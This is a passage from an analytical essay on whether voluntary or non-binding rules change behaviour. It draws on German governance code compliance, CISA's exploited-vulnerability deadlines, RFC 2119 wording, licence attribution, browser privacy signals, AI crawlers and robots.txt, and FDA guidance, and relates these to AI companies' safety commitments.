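Companies have a say in which rules get the strong wording. The Deutsches Aktieninstitut, which represents listed companies, responded to a redraft of the code in *Stellungnahme zu dem vorgeschlagenen Kodex 2022* (2022). The paper says consultation prevented an unnecessary rise in declared departures, and its subtitle urges the commission to use suggestions. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, objected to another draft partly because it would have treated suggestions like recommendations.

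The commission also has a reason to listen, because if half of all companies reject a recommendation, their declarations make this embarrassingly public. Hardly anybody will find out if companies reject the same rule issued as a suggestion.

This alone could produce a large gap in compliance. The three least popular of the 132 recommendations in the 2025 report are to make executives wait four years for their variable pay, to pay most of it in shares or a similar form, and to set up a nomination committee. On average, 40 percent of companies reject each one. If the commission relabeled these three as suggestions and no company changed its behavior, compliance would be 60 percent for the suggestions and 89 percent for the remaining recommendations. A researcher who compared the two averages would find a gap of 29 percentage points, even though the wording had no effect.

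Averages are even less trustworthy because there are so few suggestions. According to the Berlin Center of Corporate Governance's *Text des Deutschen Corporate Governance Kodex* (2020), the December 2019 version of the code has 121 recommendations but only seven suggestions. If every company stopped following one suggestion that all had followed before, the average for suggestions would fall by 14 percentage points.

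A better test would track compliance with one rule as the commission changed it from "sollte" to "soll", and compare it with compliance with similar rules that kept their wording. Even that would combine the effect of a stronger word with the effect of a duty to explain. I suspect the duty matters more, since it gives shareholders and journalists something to read, but the German surveys can't separate the two effects.

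Anthropic's promise to report noteworthy deviations from its stated safeguards works much like a recommendation in the German Corporate Governance Code. Frontier AI companies are at least as prominent as DAX companies, which suggests that comply or explain could work well for them. But German law requires companies to declare their deviations from recommendations, whereas Anthropic has only promised to report its own and decides for itself which are noteworthy.

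### Security flaws with a federal deadline

In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public catalog of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Civilian federal agencies must fix these flaws, while CISA only urges everyone else to do so. *BOD 22-01*, the binding directive that set up the catalog, by default gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix those first recorded before 2021. An agency that could not fix a flaw in time had to take the affected system off its network, and CISA granted no waivers.

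Agencies also had to report their progress through a federal dashboard, or file updates every two weeks if they had not connected to it. SecurityWeek reports that the directive did not penalize agencies that missed deadlines. The directive was therefore legally binding, precise and monitored, but had hardly any formal sanction. This combination is rare and useful for studying non-binding norms.

The best public comparison comes from Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security by scanning the internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's 2023 scans of about 1.4 million organizations, which could detect 195 of the flaws in the catalog. Federal agencies, which were legally required to meet the catalog's deadlines, fixed 63 percent more of these flaws on time than other organizations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical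 flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6 percent on time, and other organizations fixed 34.2 percent.

The deadline is an imperfect measure for comparing the two groups, because only agencies were required to meet it. If every agency fixed a flaw on day 20 of 21 and every company fixed it on day 22, agencies would score 100 percent and companies zero, despite being only two days apart. Edwards reports the share fixed on time for each group rather than the median repair time, so the 15-point difference may exaggerate how much longer attackers could exploit a company's systems. It could also understate it, if companies that miss the deadline tend to miss it by months.

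CISA's own figures also show more improvement at federal agencies. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators enrolled in CISA's scanning service. These are relative declines, reported without the starting shares. If the share fell from 50 to 14 percent at agencies and from 20 to 13.8 percent in the other group, the two groups would have ended with almost the same share. CISA also has an interest in showing that its directive worked.

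Organizations with no duty to fix listed flaws also improved. Cybersecurity Dive describes a CISA report in which critical infrastructure organizations cut their repair times for these flaws over two years, by 50 percent for critical flaws and 25 percent for high-severity ones. There is a selection effect, because organizations that sign up for free scanning probably care more about security than most. They also get regular reports on what to fix.

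In Bitsight's data for all organizations, half of the detected flaws in the catalog were gone within about 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies make up a tiny part of that sample, so the difference mostly reflects organizations that were free to ignore the catalog. Severity accounts for some of the difference, but even among critical flaws the listed ones disappeared 2.6 times faster. Among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. The non-binding list may not explain the faster fixes, because attackers were already using every flaw on it, and a company that reads about break-ins elsewhere has good reason to hurry whether or not CISA recommends it.

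Federal agencies differ from other organizations in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. Edwards found that larger organizations fix flaws faster, and many agencies are very large. A 2019 directive had also already required agencies to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems, which are generally the only ones Bitsight can see, so some of the agencies' lead may date from before the catalog. But agencies may also run more old, hard-to-repair systems, in which case the later directive achieved more than the raw gap suggests.

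A stronger study would measure how much faster each group fixes listed flaws than unlisted ones of the same severity and age, then compare the two groups. This would control for any general difference in how quickly they fix flaws. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) notes that little data is available on how such mandates affect organizations.

The 15 points are best read as a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that set agencies apart, including the deadline, the reporting and the legal duty. I think most of any real effect came from the deadline and the reporting, because an agency's security team had a date to plan around and knew that CISA would see an overdue flaw. A voluntary scheme with the same dates and dashboard would also have provided both. But no group had the dates and dashboard without the legal duty, so I can't confirm this from the data.

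On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on low-risk ones. ExecutiveGov reports that it revokes the 2019 directive and bases urgency partly on whether an affected system is publicly exposed and how much control an attacker would gain. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that some known flaws in government systems now have no fixed deadline. If agencies keep reporting on these flaws, researchers could check whether repairs slow down without a deadline. They would have to account for CISA also having told agencies that these flaws are less urgent.

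### MUST and SHOULD in internet standards

Internet standards come closer to testing the effect of wording alone, because programmers can generally break a weak or a strong rule without legal consequences. Most of these standards use capitalized words that Scott Bradner defined in RFC 2119 in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means a programmer may have good reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but should understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional.

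RFC 2119, however, tells authors to use MUST sparingly, and only where programs need a rule in order to work together or where breaking it could cause harm. A mail program that marks the end of a message in its own way will lose messages, and its users will soon switch to another one. If programmers follow MUST more often than SHOULD, one reason is that breaking a MUST often stops their software from working. The focal point theory applies here too, with a technical failure in place of a crash at the junction.

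Compliance is imperfect even when rules are mandatory. *MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE* (2020) scanned the internet to see whether computers follow basic requirements of TCP, the protocol most of them use to exchange data reliably. It tested only rules that every TCP program MUST implement, and a non-negligible number of computers still failed. Some failures may come from equipment along the route that alters the traffic. The paper also notes that these standards are informal texts that leave room for interpretation, despite the capitalized words, so some programmers may have broken a rule they thought they were following.

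Despite its title, the study did not test any SHOULD rules, so it cannot compare compliance with MUST and SHOULD. A fair comparison would need MUST rules that a program can break without obvious trouble. TCP has some, such as the rule that a receiving computer must verify a checksum, a number that reveals whether data was damaged on the way. A program that skips this step will seem to work well most of the time, because most data arrives intact. If programmers followed such rules much more often than SHOULD rules whose violations are equally hard to notice, the choice of word would be a plausible explanation, although standards writers may also save MUST for the rules they consider most important.

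Treating each computer in such a scan as a separate observation would overstate its precision. Millions of machines run the same few operating systems, so a single decision by Linux's maintainers can determine whether a large share of them comply. The effective sample size would be the number of programming teams, perhaps a few dozen.

AI safety rules are more like the checksum than the mail program. A model whose developer skips a safety test will still answer questions, and customers may notice nothing wrong. Labeling the test a MUST would therefore not create the practical pressure that makes programmers follow many internet standards.

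## Open-source licences, data licences and machine-readable requests

Copyright owners who give their work away can still ask for something in return, such as credit, and can choose how much legal force to give the request. They can make credit a condition of the licence, have users promise it in a contract, or simply request it. The desired behaviour is the same in all three cases, and because much of the software and data is public, researchers can check whether users comply.

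### A dispute about model trains

The difference decided an American case about model railway software. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of programmers who wrote DecoderPro, free software for programming the chips that control model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a competing product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

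The trial court held that Katzer might have broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, and it refused to order the company to stop. The Federal Circuit set this decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). It reasoned that the phrase "provided that" usually creates a condition under California law. Someone who ignores a condition copies without permission, which infringes copyright, and a court can order them to stop.

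If the same terms had been only contractual promises, Jacobsen would have had to sue for breach of contract. Both sides accepted that there might be no way to calculate damages for a breach, so Katzer might have paid nothing. A request would have been weaker still, because American copyright law gives authors no automatic right to credit, so a user who ignores a request for it does nothing unlawful.

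The expected legal sanction *L* in the compliance inequality is therefore highest for a condition and zero for a request. But *L* is tiny even for a condition if hardly any offenders end up in court.

### Licence terms lost between Hugging Face and GitHub

Many developers publish AI models and datasets on the website Hugging Face, and other developers use them in software they publish on GitHub. The most common open licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. They mainly require anyone who passes the work on to keep the licence text and copyright notice, which usually means copying a short file.

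*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often downstream projects keep these notices. It found 2,104 links to GitHub applications from the few models that had a full licence text and a copyright notice. The application kept the model's notice in 121 of these cases, or 5.75 percent. Models trained on properly documented datasets kept the dataset's notice more often, in 16 of 58 cases.

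The true rate of breach is probably lower than these figures. The researchers identified applications by looking for code that loads a model, but such code often tells the user's computer to download the model from Hugging Face. In that case the application's developer doesn't pass on a copy, so the condition may not apply. The audit is better evidence that developers rarely include notices with models than that 94 percent of these developers broke the law.

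A comparison within the same audit is more revealing. Among works labeled with these licences, 74.2 percent of the GitHub applications included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2 percent of the models and 2.3 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face. Even among 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 works had both. (Owners who leave out their own licence text don't breach it, but they give everyone else nothing to copy.)

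The legal terms were the same on both sites, so legal force can't explain this gap. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the sites' design explains it. GitHub users see a list of files, and by convention one of them is the licence. Hugging Face asks publishers to name a licence in their model's description, and most don't add the full text. An upload form that added it automatically might improve compliance more than a threat to sue.

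An earlier study gives a higher rate of breach for licences in general, but the figure depends heavily on the rules applied. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 362,424 links between models and GitHub projects and judged that 35.5 percent violated the model's licence. Under the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool, the rate at this model-to-project stage was only 3.2 percent.

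Most of the difference comes from licences written specially for AI models, which the EU rules don't cover. In 109,214 of the 128,568 apparent violations, a project used a model with such a licence but had a permissive licence itself. The remaining violations make up 5.3 percent of all links. A permissive licence on the project doesn't prove a violation, because these AI licences commonly let developers license their own code differently as long as they include the model's original terms.

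The study also found that copyleft licences, which require people who build on a work to share the result under the same or compatible terms, carried over from model to project in 25.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the special AI licences. Copyleft has a longer record of enforcement, including a French appeal court's award of substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024. There is also a selection effect, since developers who choose copyleft models are more likely to believe in sharing their own code.

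### Asking for credit instead of requiring it

Some institutions have chosen to request credit for their data rather than require it. They release the data under CC0, a legal tool that owners use to give up their rights as far as the law allows, including any right to require credit. They then publish "community norms" that ask for credit. Europeana, a European online collection of material from museums, libraries and archives, does this through its usage guidelines. Dryad, a repository for research data, relies on the scholarly custom of citing one's sources.

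The natural comparison is with data under Creative Commons' attribution licence, which makes credit a condition of use. Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit covered neither that licence nor the request, so it can't show whether requiring credit produces more of it than requesting it does. Its results do suggest that a request would not have to work very well to match a condition that nobody checks.

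A high citation rate at Dryad would be hard to generalise from. Under any licence, scientists who use someone's data without citing it risk an accusation of misconduct, and a journal's reviewers may notice the omission. A better test would follow a repository that switched from the attribution licence to CC0 and compare how often users credited similar datasets before and after. Even then, users might keep giving credit out of habit for a few years.

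### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Responsible AI licences, or RAIL, restrict what people may do with a model, for example by forbidding its use for surveillance or disinformation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences to make responsible use "legally enforceable". *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. The image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama 2 both have such restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1 percent of models have licences with these restrictions, while 61.5 percent have ordinary open-source licences.

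Lawyers disagree about whether developers could enforce the restrictions. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile, as Jewitt and colleagues report. One difficulty is that courts could decide that nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Jacobsen's conditions were enforceable because nobody disputed that he owned the copyright in his railway software. Without a copyright, a developer might still sue users who agreed to a contract, but someone who got the weights from a friend may not have agreed to one.

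A RAIL clause may therefore be worded as a condition but have the legal force of a promise or a request. Unlike a safety framework that calls itself voluntary, such a clause would appear more binding than it is. Users may comply anyway if they believe the clause binds them, as many of Furth-Matzkin's hypothetical tenants did with void lease clauses.

The 0.4 percent figure measures whether developers carry the licence over to their own projects, so we can't infer from it that users widely ignore the restrictions. A developer who drops the licence from a translation app may never have wanted to use the model for anything forbidden, such as spying on people. The people who matter most are the few who do want to use it that way, and they can run a downloaded copy on their own computers, where the model's developer can't see them. *New Tools are Needed* argues that developers lack the means to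 track whether users follow these clauses.

### Two signals that ask websites not to track people

Web browsers have sent two similar privacy requests with very different legal force. Do Not Track was a setting that asked websites not to follow a user's activity around the web, but sites were free to ignore it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Do Not Track* explains that, from 2014, a California law required sites that collect identifying information to state in their privacy policies how they respond to the signal.

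This was a comply-or-explain rule that didn't require a reason, and it achieved little. Twitter honored the signal for several years but stopped in 2017. Most privacy policies that mentioned the signal rejected it. *Whose Hands Are in the Finnish Cookie Jar?* (2018) counted third-party cookies, small files that advertisers and others use to recognize a browser, on Finnish websites with the setting on and off. The setting made no notable difference, and many sites stored more cookies when it was on. The web standards body W3C ended its work on the signal in January 2019 and published the *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* specification (2019) as a note rather than a standard.

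German companies follow most of their governance code under a similar duty to disclose, so disclosure alone doesn't determine whether companies comply. Shareholders and proxy advisers read the German declarations, and shareholders can vote against a board. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and a site that honored Do Not Track risked losing advertising income while its competitors went on tracking.

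Global Privacy Control sends a comparable request, but California law requires businesses above certain thresholds to treat it as an instruction not to sell or share the user's data. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that 235 of the 25,000 most popular websites honored it in November 2022, and 715 did in January 2023, when amendments to the state's privacy law took effect. The number reached 814 in November 2023. Many of the other sites were probably too small for the law to cover.

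The signal already had legal force before the jump, so the jump is not clear evidence of what happens when a rule becomes binding. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that partly concerned its failure to honor the signal. The amendments also rewarded sites that respected the signal by no longer requiring them to display an opt-out link. Fear of a similar case and a wish to remove an unattractive link could both have contributed to the jump.

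Later studies focused on websites that the law probably covers. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, tested sites that sell or share data and record users' choices in a standard form. Between 43 and 45 percent of them fully registered the opt-out in three tests between December 2023 and April 2024. Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, measured cookies in mid-2025 on 602 sites that the law covers. Turning the signal on reduced the total number of advertising and tracking cookies by 55 percent.

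Companies' claims of compliance were a poor guide to their conduct. Among covered sites whose privacy policies claimed to honor the signal, 39 percent set just as many of these cookies when they received it as when they didn't. Dawoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a violation, since the law regulates the sale and sharing of data rather than cookies. They also found that 29 percent of covered sites' privacy policies claimed to support the signal, compared with 13 percent for sites outside the law. Some businesses seem willing to support the signal without a legal duty, though a few may have copied the text from another company's policy.

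More recent figures also show many apparent breaches. PPC Land reports that the privacy company webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address in March 2026, and that 55 percent set advertising cookies despite the signal. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray markets its software to lawyers who bring privacy cases, so the company has an interest in finding violations.

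Hausladen and colleagues attribute the low adoption of Do Not Track to the lack of any duty to comply, and the evidence mostly supports them. The studies cover different years, countries and kinds of website, but the change from almost no sites responding to roughly half is too large for those differences alone to explain. However, the label and the penalties changed together, as they did with the British device rules.

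The law's limited success is consistent with low expected penalties. Breaches are easy to detect, since anyone can watch which cookies a site sets, but penalties are rare. The Record mentions only two, Sephora's and a $2.75 million fine for Disney in February 2026. A large site could reasonably expect to earn more from tracking than it would lose in fines. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, reports that California's privacy regulator voted in August 2026 to advance new rules on opt-out signals.

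### AI crawlers and robots.txt

AI companies also receive machine-readable requests. A website can publish a file named robots.txt that tells crawlers, the programs that automatically download web pages, which parts of the site to avoid. The convention dates from 1994, but its formal standard, RFC 9309, was not published until 2022. The standard says that the rules are not a form of access authorization, so a crawler that ignores them does not bypass any technical barrier. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a newer file called ai.txt goes further and explicitly states that nothing enforces it.

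Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how crawlers respond to robots.txt by changing the file on one busy university website every two weeks in early 2025. After a baseline period, they used the file to ask crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay within one section of the site, and finally to stay out altogether. They exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, from the last two requests.

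The table shows the share of requests from some AI companies' crawlers that followed the rules. Under the full ban, crawlers were still allowed to download the robots.txt file.

| Crawler | Company | Publicly promised to obey robots.txt | Stayed within the permitted section | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
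| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13.1% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

Operators' public promises predicted their crawlers' behaviour fairly well, unlike the claims in privacy policies. Of the 18 crawlers of all kinds whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt, 11 followed the full ban in at least 90 percent of their requests. The five whose operators had made no such promise each followed it in at most 38 percent. Kim and colleagues also describe a smaller test in which six AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt as their operators had promised, while ByteDance, which had made no promise, ran a crawler that did not obey.

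This could easily be a selection effect, because a company that already intends to obey loses nothing by promising. The promise itself could also increase compliance if it gives engineers a rule to follow or critics something to quote. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that some large AI companies followed a single website's request that seemed burdensome, without a clear legal duty to do so.

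Some of the apparent breaches may not be deliberate. Fewer than 40 percent of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt at least once a week, so some may have been following outdated rules. Others may have been impostors, since anyone can give a crawler a well-known company's name. The first problem fits the managerial school's account of non-compliance, and more frequent checks would fix it without any penalty.

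Average compliance across all crawlers fell from 62 percent for the waiting time to 31 percent for the single section and 26 percent for the full ban. This looks like the familiar trade-off between depth and compliance, though the measurements exaggerate it because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to. Part of the 62 percent therefore reflects no change in behaviour.

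The averages also give more weight to crawlers that make more requests. Suppose nine crawlers obey a full ban, each downloading robots.txt ten times and nothing else, while a tenth ignores the ban and downloads 910 pages. Average compliance is 9 percent, even though nine of the ten crawlers obeyed. The 26 percent figure is therefore more useful to a website owner worried about traffic than to someone asking how many companies respect the rules.

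Robots.txt may not remain just a request. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites an argument that ignoring it can already have legal consequences, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI commit to following it. Obeying it also means giving up more text than it once did. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the training collections studied. An AI company that lost little by giving up a few pages in early 2025 may be less willing to obey if all the sites it most wants to copy ask it to stay away.

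## Official guidance that says it is not binding

A website owner who asks crawlers to stay away can do little to a company that ignores the request. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more leverage, because nobody can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Its guidance documents carry the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". In a typical one, on what companies may say about their products, the FDA adds that the text "is not binding on FDA or the public" and that companies can use another approach if it satisfies the law. Drug companies still follow most of the recommendations in these documents.

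Agencies write such disclaimers largely with courts in mind. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to publish a draft and consider public comments before making a binding rule, a process that can take years. An agency can issue guidance without these steps because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone. Courts can strike down guidance that binds in practice, but *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) explains that judges mainly check the text for words such as "shall". A former head of civil enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Parrillo that a standard disclaimer would usually satisfy a court. An executive at a drug manufacturer thought it would be a "really uphill" battle to get past the non-binding language in FDA guidance. The disclaimer can therefore make guidance harder for companies to challenge.

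### Why companies follow guidance

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each and without a fixed list of questions. About half worked in industry and a quarter in federal agencies, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, funded the research. Parrillo first asked contacts there for the names of people who knew guidance from experience, and those people suggested others. This is a good way to find experts, but the sample isn't representative, so the study can't show what share of companies follow guidance.

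Companies' strongest reason to follow the guidance was that they needed an agency's approval. One former senior FDA official said the way to get a drug approved was to find out what the FDA wants and then do it without arguing. The official also thought companies should be grateful to learn, before spending $100 million on a study, that the FDA would reject its design. Suppose that departing from guidance would save a company $5 million on such a study but add a 10 percent chance that the FDA would reject the results. If rejection meant repeating the study, the added risk would have an expected cost of $10 million, more than the company would save, so it would follow the guidance even though no law requires it to.

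The risk of a delayed approval can be enough to make companies follow non-binding guidance. Carmakers need an EPA certificate for each new model, and waiting a year or two for one could let a competitor get ahead. Paper mills also need EPA permits, but a mill that applies on time can keep operating under its old permit until the new one arrives. According to a former senior EPA official, mills push back against the agency in ways that carmakers don't dare to.

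Companies also follow guidance to stay on good terms with an agency they will meet again. Most banks have a visit from examiners every one to three years, and the largest have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, so banks want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". Another interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, estimated how much this goodwill is worth. A business line that brought in $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonizing a regulator by departing from guidance, but one worth $100 million might. (AI companies could come to depend on the goodwill of the EU's AI Office, their supervisor under the AI Act, in a similar way.)

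Some of the fear behind this behavior may be unfounded. Several people who knew the FDA well said its reviewers judge each drug on the data and don't punish companies for disputes elsewhere. But a company that wrongly expects retaliation has the same reason to comply as one that expects it correctly, much as a void lease clause can deter tenants who think it is valid.

The staff who handle guidance are often not lawyers. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments, whose main job is to maintain relations with the FDA, and many finance and healthcare firms employ large numbers of compliance officers. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said that regulatory affairs staff see guidance as "the law", even when the company's own lawyers tell them it isn't. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone ever asking whether the company could depart from guidance. A disclaimer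 can't weaken compliance much if the people who decide what to do ignore it.

### Where companies feel free to depart

All the guidance in the table below is officially non-binding, but interviewees described very different responses to it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises both large banks and "nonbanks", such as payday lenders and debt collectors.

| Companies | What the agency can do | How companies treat guidance |
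|---|---|---|
| Drug makers seeking approval | Refuse or delay permission to sell | Almost always follow it |
| Pesticide makers before registration | Refuse or delay permission to sell | Follow it |
| Pesticide makers after registration | Cancel the registration, but only through a long proceeding | Can afford to refuse |
| Large banks | Examine them regularly and hold up mergers | Usually follow it |
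| Nonbanks | Sue them, and examine some of them | Often take their chances |
| Most employers, on workplace safety | Inspect each about once a century and usually impose small fines | Often don't follow it |

The two rows on pesticides are the most informative because they concern the same companies and agency. An EPA official said that before a manufacturer has permission to sell, it will do whatever the registration office asks, but afterward it can reply "thanks, we're not interested." The disclaimer is the same in both cases, so something else must explain the change, most likely the agency's power to withhold approval.

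The evidence from workplace safety is weaker. A former regional official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all", but added that such companies found it hard enough to comply with the binding rules. Public Citizen, a campaign group, put typical fines at $3,000 to $5,000. Small employers may therefore ignore the guidance, whatever its legal status, because they lack expertise and expect no inspection. A different agency inspects mines four times a year, and mine operators receive guidance constantly and treat it as a normal part of business.

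Legal status mattered more where an agency had to take offenders to court. The Federal Trade Commission sued about 25 companies that were cheating people in debt, and had to prove in each case that the company's conduct was illegal. Many others carried on. According to David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, a binding rule that defined the illegal conduct made later cases quick to win and forced the swindlers to stop. The rule raised the expected legal sanction by making lawsuits cheaper, which is a different effect from labeling a norm "binding".

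Brown's (2010) master's thesis, *How Has the FDA’s and the Medical Products Industry’s Use of Guidance*, gives a rough idea of how much attitudes vary within one industry. Brown interviewed 18 people who worked for or advised makers of medical products. Four said their companies treated guidance as equivalent to law, and four treated it almost as law to avoid the FDA's attention. Six implemented the most critical recommendations, and the last four regarded guidance as suggestions and used only what made sense for their business.

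Eight of 18 is 44 percent, but even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 69 percent. Brown's sample was not random, and seven of the interviewees were consultants, who may see more guidance than a typical manager. In line with Parrillo's account, 17 of the 18 used guidance for questions that arise before a product goes on sale, when they need the FDA's permission, and fewer used it for inspections or for monitoring products already on the market.

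Brown also describes a company that relied on the non-binding status of guidance and won. The FDA sought an injunction against Utah Medical Products, which had tested its manufacturing processes by methods that differed from those in guidance documents. In 2005 the court held that the company had complied fully with the regulations. The disclaimer is therefore legally accurate, but a company may have to fight its regulator in court to benefit from it.

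### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to give livestock antibiotics to speed their growth, which can lead bacteria to evolve resistance to drugs that people need. In December 2013 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove growth promotion from the approved uses of antibiotics that are important in human medicine, and to put the remaining uses in feed and water under a veterinarian's oversight. The request, FDA's *CVM GFI #213 New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (2013), is usually called Guidance 213, and its full title describes the changes as voluntary.

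The two largest veterinary drug companies, Elanco and Zoetis, agreed the same day, according to MPR News' *Drug companies accept FDA plan to phase out some animal antibiotic uses* (2013). By March 2014, 25 of the 26 companies involved had agreed, and they accounted for 99.95 percent of sales of the affected products, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reports that 25 of 26 Antibiotic Makers Will Comply with* (2014). PBS's *25 pharmaceutical companies will phase out animal antibiotics* (2014) reports that the FDA did not name the remaining company. By January 2017, every affected company had complied, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Animal Drug Companies Fulfill Commitment to Change Antibiotic Labels* (2017).

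Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to an analysis of federal data by the campaign group Farm Forward (*The Most Medicated Bird on the Table*, 2026).

Sales then stayed fairly level for several years. CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024) puts them at 6.1 million kilograms in 2023, which the FDA (2024) says was 37 percent below the 2015 peak. That implies a peak of about 9.7 million kilograms. In 2024 sales rose 16 percent to roughly 7.1 million kilograms, still 27 percent below the peak. The FDA warns that the amount companies sold may differ from the amount farmers used.

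The fall in sales is poor evidence that farmers respond to non-binding requests. Once a manufacturer removed growth promotion from a drug's label, using the drug to promote growth became effectively illegal. The guidance was voluntary for 26 companies, but their compliance imposed a binding restriction on every farm that bought from them.

Manufacturers could also keep selling the same drugs to treat, control or prevent disease, which limited their losses from the request. Results varied greatly between species. From 2016 to 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell 55 percent for chickens, 17 percent for cattle and 13 percent for pigs, but rose 14 percent for turkeys. The guidance applied to all four, so differences in disease, farming methods or customers' demands must explain much of the variation.

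Manufacturers had reasons to expect to be forced to comply if they refused. The FDA gave them three years and said it would then consider further action under its existing powers. An official at a public interest organization told Parrillo that the companies complied partly because they expected a law or binding rule requiring the same thing, and partly because they needed the FDA's approval for other products.

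The threat was not very strong, though. The FDA had proposed restricting penicillin and tetracyclines in feed in 1977, never acted, and withdrew the proposals in 2011. A manufacturer that looked only at this record could have expected to wait decades for a binding rule. The need for future approvals may therefore have mattered more, but one interviewee's opinion isn't enough to establish that.

The FDA made a similar request in 2026. It said that more than 100 antibiotics used in feed had no defined limit on how long farmers could give them, and it asked manufacturers to add limits voluntarily. CIDRAP's *Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms* reports that campaigners want the agency to go further and withdraw approval for uses in feed and water that aren't tied to a diagnosed illness.

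### An order to add disclaimers

Interviews record people's stated reasons, and nobody can reliably report what they would have done if a document had lacked its disclaimer. Some of Parrillo's interviewees also had a stake in the answer, since a company that wants to weaken guidance has reason to describe it as coercive. This second problem is less serious because former officials and campaigners who wanted stricter regulation often gave the same account. Public Citizen's staff, for example, agreed that the FDA has the most power over companies before it approves their products.

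The first problem is harder to overcome. Comparing pesticide makers before and after registration shows that companies often follow guidance despite a disclaimer when an agency has power over them, but it doesn't show whether they would follow it more closely without the disclaimer. For example, 90 percent of companies could follow guidance that has a disclaimer when 95 percent would follow it without one. Interviewees might still say that everybody follows guidance, even though the disclaimer would have doubled the number of companies that don't.

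A change in federal policy might have provided a test of whether such statements weaken compliance. In October 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that required agencies, with limited exceptions, to state clearly in their guidance that it does not bind the public. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. It is still unknown whether companies followed guidance less during those 15 months, and Parrillo's interviews ended too early to help answer that question.

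An obvious test would compare agencies that had to add disclaimers with agencies that already used them. The FDA would belong in the second group, because its 2000 regulation already required a prominent statement that guidance is non-binding. If disclaimers themselves weaken compliance, companies' compliance with the first group's guidance should have fallen relative to their compliance with the second group's.

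Even a careful comparison would have trouble isolating the disclaimer's effect. The order also made agencies publish their guidance in searchable databases and invite comments on the most significant documents, which could have improved compliance by making guidance easier to find and more practical. The pandemic began five months later and disrupted inspections. The revocation did not provide a clean second test either, since agencies had little reason to delete disclaimers from old documents.

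In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's revocation but did not expressly restore the 2019 order. The FDA's requirement does not depend on either president's order. It also allows words such as "must" and "shall" only when describing existing legal duties, so FDA guidance differs from a binding rule in its wording as well as its heading.

### European guidelines that supervisors must answer

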